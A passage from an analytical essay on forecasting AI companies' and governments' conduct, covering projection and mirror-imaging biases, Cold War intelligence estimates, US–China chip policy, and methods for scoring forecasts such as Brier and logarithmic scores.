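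Collins also describes a 2007 experiment in which Moore and colleagues found that entrepreneurs gave too much weight to their own strengths and too little to their competitors. Too many people entered when the industry looked easy, and too few when it looked hard. If training frontier models looks hard and renting out data centres looks easy, the same neglect of competitors could produce too few frontier developers and too many data-centre providers.

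People who neglect rivals leave them out of the calculation, whereas people who project onto rivals assume that the rivals think as they do. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, plans a new data centre because its managers are sure demand will grow. If the managers project their confidence, they will predict that their rivals are about to build too. If they neglect their rivals, they will estimate Northgate's sales as though nobody else were building. They may predict their rivals' construction correctly when asked, but forget it when they estimate their own profits.

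The two mistakes can also lead to opposite decisions. Managers who wrongly assume that every rival is as eager as they are may expect a glut and cancel the data centre, while those who neglect their rivals will build it. If five companies each build enough capacity for 30% of the same market, together they will have built enough for 150% of it, even though each plan looked sensible by itself.

Outside forecasters of capital spending should therefore not assume that companies will stop when their combined plans become unprofitable. Spending exceeded analysts' annual estimates from 2024 to 2026, but this is equally consistent with companies neglecting their rivals' plans and with companies correctly judging that demand was strong. Microsoft, for example, was short of capacity in late 2025. Unused data centres and falling rental prices would be better evidence of neglect.

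### Language models as simulated people

Researchers now also use language models in place of people in surveys and experiments. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* is a November 2026 paper on this approach. If a model's default opinions affect its answers, a simulated panel of executives or investors may mostly reproduce those opinions.

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had several language models simulate dialogues on 12 questions, ranging from climate change to music, in which the speakers could change their opinions over several steps. They then separated the effect of the conversation from three biases: a pull towards the model's default opinion, a tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contained, and a pull towards the opinion of the speaker who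 went first.

Opinions quickly converged on a shared position, though the strength of each bias differed between models. Training a model further on strongly opinionated statements moved that position towards the opinions in the statements. So 100 simulated executives who agree that no company will pause may provide little more evidence than one answer from the same model.

The simulated speakers gave their own opinions and did not estimate how many people shared them, so this was not a test of false consensus. A direct test could train copies of one model towards opposite choices and then ask each copy what share of people would make each choice. If each copy, given the same facts, estimated a larger share for the choice it was trained towards than the other copy did, the model would be projecting in much the same sense as the students.

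Rerunning the sandwich-board study on a language model would be less convincing, because the model's training data probably includes accounts of the original experiment and the model may repeat the expected result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in AI agents, accounts for this kind of contamination. A new scenario would make a fairer test, although a model could still recognise the design.

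### From students to professional analysts

Analysts who cover Microsoft or Alphabet have years of accounts, company guidance and suppliers' sales figures, so they know far more about their subject than the students knew about one another. With that much evidence, an analyst's forecast should barely depend on what she would do in the company's place, so Hoch and Dawes's defence of projection would justify very little of it.

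Good data may also leave a forecaster less room to project her own views onto developers. The analysts' consensus was within 2% of Microsoft's own guidance in both September quarters examined earlier, so their personal views on spending can hardly have moved the average much. There is more room for projection in forecasts two or three years ahead, and in forecasts of pauses, which have few past cases and no quarterly guidance to draw on.

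Data don't always stop people from projecting, though. The students in the sandwich-board simulation kept projecting after they had imagined 20 people who all made the same choice. Seeing the correct figures improved students' estimates without changing how much they relied on themselves to predict others. The feedback an analyst gets every quarter might have the same effect.

Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira in which professionals such as lobbyists and journalists estimated public opinion. Their estimates reflected their own views, even though many of their jobs involve understanding the public. But they were estimating the opinions of millions of people, while a financial analyst predicts one company's decisions and soon sees the result in its accounts.

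The type of question differs too. The students estimated what share of their own group would make a choice. An analyst isn't one of the hyperscalers whose spending she forecasts, and a forecast of $50 billion doesn't show what she would have chosen herself. The size of the gap among students is therefore no basis for adding 29 points to a forecast of restraint or 29% to a forecast of capex.

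## Government estimates of rivals, and the AI competition with China

Microsoft's shareholders learn within months how much the company spent, but government analysts may wait decades to learn what a foreign rival spent, and the rival tries to hide or falsify the evidence. When they lack evidence, some analysts assume the rival will act as their own government would.

### Heuer's account of mirror imaging

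Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, called this error mirror imaging in his handbook for analysts, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, he defined it as assuming, where knowledge is missing, that the other side will do what the United States would do in its position. An analyst who starts with "if I were running the Indian Government" is doing this. Heuer accepted that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on, but told them not to put much confidence in the result.

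In one of Heuer's examples, from 1977, many US analysts dismissed signs of a nuclear test site in South Africa because they could see no enemy the country could use a bomb against. South Africa later admitted that it had built six bombs. Heuer noted that the people who knew least about South Africa were especially likely to dismiss the evidence, which fits the experiments described earlier, in which people used themselves as a guide when they knew little else. In 1998 analysts assumed that fear of US sanctions would keep India's new government from testing nuclear weapons, but it tested them anyway.

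"Mirror image" also has an older meaning, in which two rivals hold similarly distorted pictures of each other. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) cites the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that Russians and Americans had much the same distorted picture of each other, each seeing the other side as the aggressor. The two meanings lead to different forecasts, because Heuer's analyst expects the rival to behave as her own side would, while Bronfenbrenner's observers expected it to behave much worse.

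### The Cuban estimate of September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased military shipments to Cuba. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), an estimate dated 19 September, concluded that the main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government. The analysts judged that installing medium-range nuclear missiles there would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy, and thought a submarine base more likely. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

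Sherman Kent, who headed the board responsible for the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). The CIA's inspector general had searched six months of reports from human observers, more than a thousand in all, and found eight that might have pointed to offensive weapons. Kent thought that two or three of those should have made anyone stop and think, but none had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, his analysts relied on the Soviets' caution in earlier crises and on Americans' anger about Castro, which they assumed Moscow understood. He wrote that they missed the decision because they could not believe that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could make a mistake. He also claimed partial vindication, since the United States reacted as his analysts had expected and the Soviets backed down.

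A later CIA volume, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, nevertheless calls the estimate one of the greatest blunders of its kind. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, was more lenient and found that the drafters had avoided some of the errors critics accused them of. But he thought they had imagined Khrushchev as a Western rational actor who understood American public opinion. Khrushchev had calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. Kent had speculated that the Soviets thought American resolve was weakening, but Smith cites historical work showing that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared an invasion of Cuba.

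Only part of the estimate looks like projection. Soviet caution in past crises was real evidence about Soviet leaders, and an analyst from any country might have relied on it. The assumption that Khrushchev foresaw the American reaction is closer to mirror imaging, though the analysts projected their knowledge rather than their motives. They knew how the United States would respond and assumed that Soviet leaders knew too.

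Kent recalled the original wording as "highly unlikely", a judgment that a single outcome can't prove wrong. John McCone, the CIA's director, had predicted the missiles in August, but one correct guess doesn't establish that his method was better. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) describes how critics who know the outcome overrate how well they would have done.

Kent's rules for revising estimates probably did some harm too. His board reopened an estimate only when firm evidence showed a significant change, so a small increase in doubt would not have reached the official text. A forecaster on Metaculus can record such an increase within a minute, for example by moving from 3% to 8%.

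### Missile forecasts that ran high, then low

American forecasts of Soviet weapons in the 1950s were far too high. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, analysts predicted in 1955 that the Soviets would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and in 1957 that they would have 1,000 long-range missiles by mid-1961. The article attributes these errors to mirror imaging. Analysts assumed the Soviets would want a large bomber fleet because the Americans had one, and they based their estimates of Soviet missile production capacity on what American industry could do.

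Forecasts of the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, had already fallen by 1960. That year's estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, followed an extensive review of the evidence, but the agencies still disagreed. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that in 1960 the CIA forecast 150 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200. In September 1961, with much better evidence, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reduced the estimate of current strength to 10–25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented and estimated about 50.

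The table compares several forecasts with approximate counts made later.

| Forecast made | Subject | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Heavy bombers in 1960 | Nearly 800 | Under 200 |
| 1960 | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | 50, 150 or 200 | 10 or fewer |
| September 1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 75–125 (Air Force: 250) | About 100 |
| February 1962 | ICBM launchers, mid-1967 | 350–650 | About 570 |

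Mirror imaging can't explain why the Air Force's 1960 figure was four times the Army and Navy's, because all three services were American. The Air Force operated most of America's own long-range bombers and missiles, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more money. Khrushchev also tried to make the world believe he had more ICBMs than he did. A 1968 paper in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* says the estimates contributed to the political crisis but did not cause it.

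*Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) examined 51 predictions that US defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1972 about how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy, and found them systematically too low. This contradicted the belief, which many people drew from the missile gap, that the United States always overestimated its rival. The 1962 forecast in the table was about right, but later ones missed a large Soviet expansion. In 1965 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said he saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match the American strategic force. The United States stopped at 1,054 ICBMs, and by mid-1972 the Soviets had about 1,500.

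The Strategy Bridge blames mirror imaging for McNamara's error as well. It says he thought that if the United States held back, the Soviets might accept a stable balance and spend more on consumers. So mirror imaging is offered as the reason analysts expected the Soviets to build as much as American industry could, and also as the reason McNamara expected them to stop where America stopped. Both explanations are plausible, but together they show that a forecaster can't correct for mirror imaging by raising every estimate or by lowering every estimate.

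Wohlstetter offers a better test, based on American estimates of Soviet missiles for 1963. The estimates were too high for missiles that could reach the United States and too low for those that could reach only Europe, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. He called this pattern ethnocentrism. An analyst who assumed that the Soviets worried mainly about America would make both errors, whereas general alarm would have made both estimates too high.

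His broader finding remains disputed. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that US experts usually overestimated the danger and that the Soviet threat rarely exceeded their worst case. The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) found that in the 1970s the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do. American officials could therefore predict too few missiles and still exaggerate the threat.

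### What China wants from AI

Scobell and He (2026) make a similar argument about China. In *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, they warn against assuming that Chinese priorities mirror American ones. They cite official Chinese documents, including a May 2025 white paper that puts the Communist Party's rule above every other security goal. They also cite the 125% tariffs the United States imposed on China in April 2025. US officials expected the economic pain to force China to give in, but China retaliated with tariffs and limits on rare-earth exports, and the two sides later agreed to a truce. Scobell and He think US officials underestimated how much Chinese leaders needed to avoid looking weak.

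In a 2025 article, the diplomat Kurt Campbell and the political scientist Rush Doshi argued that Americans who believe China has peaked underestimate its size, manufacturing and technology. Scobell and He agree with much of this but object that capabilities alone don't reveal what a government intends to do with them.

In AI, the disagreement is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said China was racing towards AGI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu argued in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China concentrated on using the AI it already had. China's "AI Plus" plan, published the same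 month, supports their view, because it sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030 but no date for AGI.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the same of his company in February 2025, when Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan on computing over three years. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argue that China is also pursuing general AI by routes other than ever-larger language models. If they are right, analysts who look only for the American method could be mirror imaging (assuming a rival thinks as they do) and underestimating Chinese ambition.

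Both camps have good evidence, but one camp's is about the Chinese government and the other's is about Chinese companies, a difference that is lost when people ask whether "China" is racing. The government's plan is a better guide to subsidies and regulation, while the companies' statements are a better guide to what they will try to train, though executives also make such statements to attract staff and investors.

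### Chip limits and the gap between models

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In May 2024 Schmidt estimated that the United States led China in AI by two or three years. That November he said China had caught up remarkably in six months, and admitted that he had expected the chip restrictions to hold it back.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. Stanford's AI Index found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, based on scores from a site where users vote for the better of two answers. User votes can miss differences that appear on harder tasks, so the 1.7% probably understates the gap. The US government's AI testing centre found a clearer American lead in September 2025, especially in software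 engineering and cybersecurity. Even so, Epoch estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A lead of two or three years would be more than three times that average.

The restrictions may still have worked to some extent, because nobody can observe how close Chinese developers would have come without them. Liang said in 2024 that his problem was access to advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first US rules and could legally sell it to China until October 2023. Chinese developers could also learn from published research, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models.

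Forecasters who expected a long delay may therefore have overestimated how quickly the rules would take effect, or assumed that a Chinese developer needed as many chips as an American one. The second mistake would resemble the one in the missile forecasts based on American factories. Schmidt's public remarks don't show whether he made that mistake.

### The H200 chips that China hardly bought

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Many supporters and opponents of the decision expected China to buy the chips. Supporters hoped the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while opponents feared the chips would give China computing power it couldn't produce itself. In July 2026, reports described the exports as "minimal".

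The expectation was reasonable, given that Reuters reported at the end of December that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. But Beijing had discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025, and Nvidia had sold very few. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told customs agents the H200 was not permitted. Beijing then reportedly approved some purchases, with conditions.

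American rules could also have kept exports low. The Commerce Department reviewed sales case by case, required testing in the United States and capped the volume. In late February, Nvidia said the US government had approved small amounts and that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them.

Assuming that a country short of computing power would put computing power first might have meant projecting American priorities onto Beijing, although the Chinese companies' own orders supported that assumption. The more obvious mistake was to treat the companies and the government as a single buyer. American strategists had made a similar point about Soviet missiles in the 1960s. According to The Strategy Bridge, Graham Allison, then working with the research institute RAND, attributed the Soviets' early nuclear weakness to the power of the army, which had little interest in long-range missiles.

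Forecasters also had to decide how quickly to abandon their first assumption. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, in which analysts kept their broad assumptions whenever specific reports contradicted them. At least one prominent supporter of chip sales, White House adviser David Sacks, changed his mind within days of Trump's H200 announcement, saying that China seemed to be rejecting the chips because it wanted to make its own.

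### Whether a rival would match a slowdown

No public survey appears to have asked AI companies' staff or government officials whether a foreign rival would match a slowdown. The closest evidence is a 2024 Tsinghua University survey that Scobell and He describe. In it, 87.5% of Chinese respondents said the United States aimed to contain China's development, and almost half thought it was trying to subvert China's political system, although about 80% viewed American citizens neutrally or positively.

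These were members of the public, so the figures don't show what Chinese officials or AI researchers think. But they suggest why an American proposal to slow down might fail even if both governments would prefer joint restraint. Suppose each country, like Northgate, would hold back only if it thought its rival was more than 60% likely to do the same. If Washington put China's chance of holding back at 70% while Beijing put America's at 30%, Washington would hold back and Beijing would carry on. An American official who assumed that Beijing trusted Washington as much as Washington trusted Beijing would not expect this. Abbe reports that Chinese observers do view the United States more negatively than Americans view China, though American views may be moving in the same direction.

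### Two remedies

One remedy is to argue the case from the rival's position. Kent thought any competent expert already did this, and he distrusted red teams, which are groups told to think and act like the enemy. One intelligence service had recruited former communists to play the Soviet leadership, and they produced flawless Marxist solutions that Kent thought no real Soviet leader would have considered.

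Heuer was more hopeful, but he distinguished between imagining how a leader will react and acting out the role in a group. A 2011 study by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong supports this distinction. They asked students to predict decisions in nine real conflicts by thinking about how each party would see the situation. Novices were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduate students 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices instead played the parties and negotiated with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. The sample was small and none of the conflicts concerned AI, but an analyst working alone probably gains little accuracy by writing a memo from Beijing's point of view.

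Abbe's review found that taking a rival's perspective has mixed effects on negotiation. She warned that when people already feel threatened, imagining an adversary's thoughts can make them more suspicious. She recommends looking for information that would test one's assumptions. For the H200, that could have meant reading Chinese customs instructions before imagining what Beijing wanted.

In the second remedy, analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. The analyst then keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Here is the method applied to the low H200 exports, using what had been reported by the end of February 2026.

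| Evidence | Beijing's policy | US licensing | Short supply | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for over two million chips | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Against |
| About 700,000 chips in stock | Neutral | Neutral | Against | Neutral |
| Customs agents told the chip was not permitted | For | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Washington approved only small amounts | Neutral | For | Neutral | Neutral |

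Supply and demand look like weak explanations for the shortfall. Beijing's policy and US licensing may both have contributed, but the table can't be used to separate their effects. The number of unused licences would help separate them. If Washington had approved 300,000 chips and Nvidia had shipped only 5,000, licensing would explain little of the shortfall.

Smith recommended structured techniques like this one because he thought knowing about mental traps doesn't prevent them. Krueger and Clement's students kept projecting after a warning, which supports his premise, but the evidence that this technique works is poor. In a 2019 experiment, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a known answer. Those trained in it skipped some of the steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their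 judgments less consistent and less accurate. In related work, some of the same researchers found that statistically combining several analysts' judgments improved accuracy more than the method did. Combining judgments would help less if every analyst had taken the same assumption from Washington.

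## How to test these forecasts against later conduct

Governments may wait decades to check an estimate of a foreign rival, but anyone can check most forecasts about AI developers within a year or two. A fair test has five steps:

1. Record the forecast, its date and the forecaster's reasons.
2. Fix the resolution criteria and the source that will settle the question.
3. Choose a yardstick, meaning a simple forecast that a skilled forecaster ought to beat.
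4. Score both forecasts once the outcome is clear.
5. Look for the cause of any error.

The cause comes last because someone who sets out to find projection will easily find cases that seem to fit it.

### Before the outcome

Web pages change, so a tester needs a dated copy of each forecast and of the evidence that settles it. For AI news, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) provides an archived copy of each article and links some items to the forecasts they bear on.

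All forecasters should submit their numbers before the first result. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes leading a football forecasting contest at his university with a few games to go. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. A prize for first place alone encourages this caution in the leader, and it tempts someone in second place to exaggerate and hope for luck.

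Questions written after the event can be a biased sample. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that news reports mostly cover things that happened. A tester who wrote questions from 2026 headlines would therefore ask about many pauses and few of the months when companies simply kept training.

Keeping only questions that have already resolved causes a similar problem. The question "Will Northgate pause training before 2030?" can resolve Yes at any time, but it can't resolve No until 2030. A tester who collected resolved questions like this one in December 2026 would find only Yes answers. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one published test set were trivial to answer for this kind of reason. Testers can avoid the problem by including only questions whose deadlines have passed.

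A forecaster's score means little without a benchmark. Metaculus illustrates this with a story about the oracle at Delphi, whose Brier score of 0.085 sounds impressive but could reflect easy questions. A persistence forecast or the company's own guidance is a good benchmark for spending forecasts, and the base rate is a good one for forecasts of pauses.

A language model is a cheap alternative, but not for events that are already over, because it may already know the outcome. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o with a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023 to give the date of a meeting held that November, though it may have guessed. Asking several models adds little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three major models had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2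 independent ones would.

### Measuring errors in spending forecasts

The error is actual spending minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The percentage error is that error divided by the forecast. Signed bias is the average of the percentage errors, and the mean absolute error is the average ignoring their signs.

A tester should report both the mean signed error and the mean absolute error, because positive and negative errors cancel in the first. In the September quarter of 2026, the percentage errors were about +35% for Amazon, −7% for Alphabet, −11% for Microsoft and −15% for Meta. The mean signed error was about half a percent, but the mean absolute error was 17%.

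The tester also has to say whether percentage errors are divided by the forecast or by the outcome. If the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, the August 2025 consensus of $402 billion will have been too low by 82% of the forecast or 45% of the outcome. Dividing by the forecast also gives a forecast of half the outcome an error of +100% and a forecast of twice the outcome an error of −50%, although both are wrong by a factor of two. For forecasts that can be wrong by a factor of several, such as those of the cost of a training run, the logarithm of actual over forecast is fairer because it gives both mistakes the same size.

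If a forecaster's absolute error divided by the yardstick's is below 1, the forecaster did better. On the rough figures given earlier for hyperscalers' capex, analysts' error was about 0.6 times that of persistence in 2024 and about 3.3 times in 2025.

### The revision test

Forecasters who update too slowly leave a trace in their revisions. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, devised a test for it. The tester takes two consensus forecasts of the same quantity, such as capex in 2026 as predicted in July and again in October. The revision is the October forecast minus the July one, and the error is actual spending minus the October forecast. With many such pairs, the tester fits the line

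error = *c* + *β* × revision + noise.

If the October forecast made full use of the available news, the revision shouldn't predict the remaining error, and *β* should be zero. A positive *β* means that when forecasters raise their estimates, the outcome tends to be higher still, while a negative one means that revisions tend to overshoot.

Suppose the consensus was $400 billion in July and the news by October justified a forecast of $500 billion. Half the analysts update fully and half keep their old forecast, so the consensus rises to $450 billion. The revision and the expected error are both $50 billion, so *β* = 1. In general, if a share *λ* of forecasters fails to update in each period, *β* = *λ*/(1 − *λ*).

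Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated *β* at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, for forecasts of US inflation between 1969 and 2010. That implies a *λ* of about 0.55, or an average of six to seven months between updates. The estimate also fits forecasters who update every quarter but can't see the economy clearly, and so give new information less than half the weight they would if they could.

Analysts' concern for their reputation can produce the same pattern. An analyst may know that $500 billion is right but publish $450 billion because clients dislike sudden changes of story. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that *β* measures how much forecasters dislike revising if they try to keep both their errors and their revisions small, but the two economists doubted that this explained their own result, because consumers' expectations and those implied by financial markets showed a similar pattern.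 Baley and Turén (2024) found in *Lumpy Forecasts* that professionals change their inflation forecasts rarely and by large amounts. Their model explains this partly by a fixed penalty for making any revision.

A consensus forecast can react too little to news even when individual forecasters react too much. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran the test on 22 series of economic and financial forecasts in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). The coefficient was positive for the consensus in 17 of them but negative for individual forecasters in 14. For example, suppose some news should raise every forecast by $100 billion, but only half the analysts notice it, and they raise theirs by $120 billion. The consensus rises by $60 billion, which is $40 billion too little, although every analyst who revised raised their forecast by too much.

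None of these explanations involves projection, so a positive *β* is not evidence of it. Projection might not affect *β* at all. If an analyst assumes every quarter that a rival faces her own firm's borrowing limit, and therefore always forecasts $10 billion too low, that error adds to the constant *c*, and her revisions would not predict her errors. Projection would raise *β* only if it also made her discount news, for example by treating each of the rival's bond sales as the last one possible.

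Capex forecasts don't yet offer much data for this test. The 2025 revisions all concern the same outcome, so they count for little more than one observation. Ten years of quarterly forecasts for four companies would give 160 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, but these would provide less information than 160 independent pairs because the companies' spending moves together. Every forecast would also need to treat leases the same way.

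Even a well-measured coefficient may change over time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* concludes that they do not, because the economy changes in ways nobody can foresee. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that forecasters updated their forecasts faster during recessions and shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An adjustment based on the AI boom could therefore fail when spending turns down.

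### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The tester can score forecasts of pauses and withdrawals with the Brier score or the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both. The table applies both scores to four probabilities from the questions on pauses.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
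|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Polymarket, October 2026) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 10% (Kalshi, June 2026) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 2.5% (Metaculus, mid-2025) | 0.95 | 0.0006 | 3.69 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% (Metaculus, October 2025) | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

Kalshi's 10% forecast scores 0.81 if Kalshi counted OpenAI's August pause as a Yes. Metaculus's 2.5% forecast scores 0.0006, assuming its question resolved No. These scores don't show that the Metaculus forecasters were better, because the two groups answered different questions about different periods.

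The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. If an event happens, the Brier score for a forecast of 0.1% is only slightly worse than for one of 2.5%. The log score is nearly twice as bad, and a forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty. The log score therefore suits a government that would be badly hurt by ruling out something that then happened. MacKay notes that the Brier score is easier to break down into its causes.

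In the opening example's invented record of 40 company-quarters, Ana's base rate of 10% gets an average score of 0.09. Finding that rate takes only counting, so its score is a baseline for judging other forecasts. A forecaster who gives Ben's 40% after a security breach and 5% otherwise averages about 0.077, which is 14% better. She would have to repeat this on new quarters to show skill, because anyone can write a rule that fits a record they have already seen.

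People usually judge forecasters after something dramatic happens, which can reward the less accurate ones. Suppose the true chance of a pause is 15% each quarter, and one forecaster always says 15% while another always says 90%. If a newspaper checks only the quarters with a pause, the 90% forecaster gets a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.01 and the 15% forecaster gets 0.72. Over all quarters, the 90% forecaster averages about 0.69 and the 15% forecaster about 0.13. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes this problem, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that it gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), some recent comparisons of weather models made this mistake by scoring only the forecasts for extreme events that occurred.

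Counting hits without probabilities is an even weaker test. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count as half and 67% if they count in full. The report deserves credit for publishing its misses, but without probabilities or a baseline, readers can't tell whether 48% is poor, as it would be for safe predictions, or remarkable, as it would be for bold ones. The single average pace in AI 2027's self-assessment has a similar weakness.

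### How little twenty questions prove

Suppose the true chance of a pause is 15% on each of 20 independent questions. The expected number of pauses is three, but the chance of none is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, and the chance of exactly one is about 14%. So about 18% of the time there will be one pause or none, and someone who said 5% on every question will look well calibrated.

That forecaster will also get a better Brier score than a rival who correctly said 15% if there are fewer than two pauses. If there are exactly two, which happens about 23% of the time, they tie. The rival therefore fails to win about 40% of the time.

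With 100 questions, the chance of that falls to about 10%. But asking one question per quarter about each of four companies produces only 16 a year, so collecting 100 would take more than six years, and the companies may have changed by then. A tester can get results sooner by adding questions about delayed releases and restricted access, but those would test skill at predicting restraint in general, which may differ from skill at predicting pauses.

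### Complications when the subject is a company

A company can hide what it does. OpenAI took about three weeks to disclose that it had ended its September pause, and a question that closed before then could have resolved wrongly. Forecasting questions can instead ask what will be public by a certain date. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a pause and a 60% chance that the company would disclose it in time, she should answer 12%. A good score would then partly reflect how well she predicted secrecy.

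Regular technical disclosures would help more. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how its pre-training perplexity has improved over time and proposed using it as a measure of pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. If every developer reported it each month, a flat line could reveal an unannounced pause, though it could also mean that the research had gone badly. Developers would also still be reporting their own results.

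A company's announcement can also differ from its conduct. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed reports that OpenAI would no longer train frontier models on the live internet. According to one entry, the change applied to future models, while according to another, OpenAI had already stopped. A forecast question about the announcement would resolve Yes in either case, but the answer to whether this training had ended by a given day would depend on OpenAI's own statements and on which report the judge read.

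Outcomes at different companies often move together, because one accident or new law can affect them all. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions are worth about as much as three independent ones for judging an average, since 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) is roughly 3. Paleka and colleagues warn that correlated questions reward gambling. A forecaster who answers every question as though a major accident were certain has a better chance of ranking first than one who reports honest probabilities. Testers should group linked questions and count each group as roughly one result.

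Some forecasts depend on a condition that never occurs. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that Northgate will leave a country if a bill passes, and the bill fails, her forecast can't be scored. If she also gives the chance that the bill passes, the tester can multiply the two, as in the earlier examples of withdrawal, to get the chance that the bill passes and Northgate leaves. That forecast can always be scored, but when the bill fails, the score doesn't test the 60%. The bills that pass are also not a fair sample, because the most believable threats to leave may stop other bills from passing.

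Finally, a forecast can change what the company does. *Forecaster's Dilemma* cites earlier marketing research on forecasts that influence which products a company develops or advertises. A prediction that rivals will spend $1,300 billion may persuade an AI developer's board to approve another data centre, and a published 40% chance of a pause may lead worried investors to contact the company. A tester could ask forecasters for two sets of predictions, publish one chosen at random and keep the other sealed. If the published forecasts were repeatedly more accurate than equally careful sealed ones, the companies may have been responding to them.

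### A direct test of projection

No published study appears to have tested whether people who forecast AI developers' conduct project their own limits onto the developers. The closest design is a preregistered laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). The researchers planned to recruit 300 people, ask them to predict GPT-4o's choices, and check whether each person's predictions followed their own choices. A second experiment compared projection onto GPT-4o with projection onto other people.

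*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to predict their own group's median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040. AI researchers and policy experts guessed 32% on average, but the actual median was 50%. If they had all assumed that their colleagues agreed with them, their average guess should have been close to the group's average estimate. Projection is therefore probably not the main reason for the gap, though an average can differ from a median. The question was also about colleagues' opinions, not a company's decisions.

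A direct test could begin with a simulated market in which researchers pay 300 analysts to run small data-centre companies. A lottery decides which half of the analysts can borrow. Each analyst then states her own company's limits, estimates a rival's limits and forecasts what the rival will spend. Half of those who can borrow and half of those who can't are told that the rival has just sold $30 billion of bonds. The rest are told nothing about the rival's finances, which makes four groups of 75.

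The researchers fit the line

forecast = *a* + *b* × own + *c* × told + *d* × own × told + noise,

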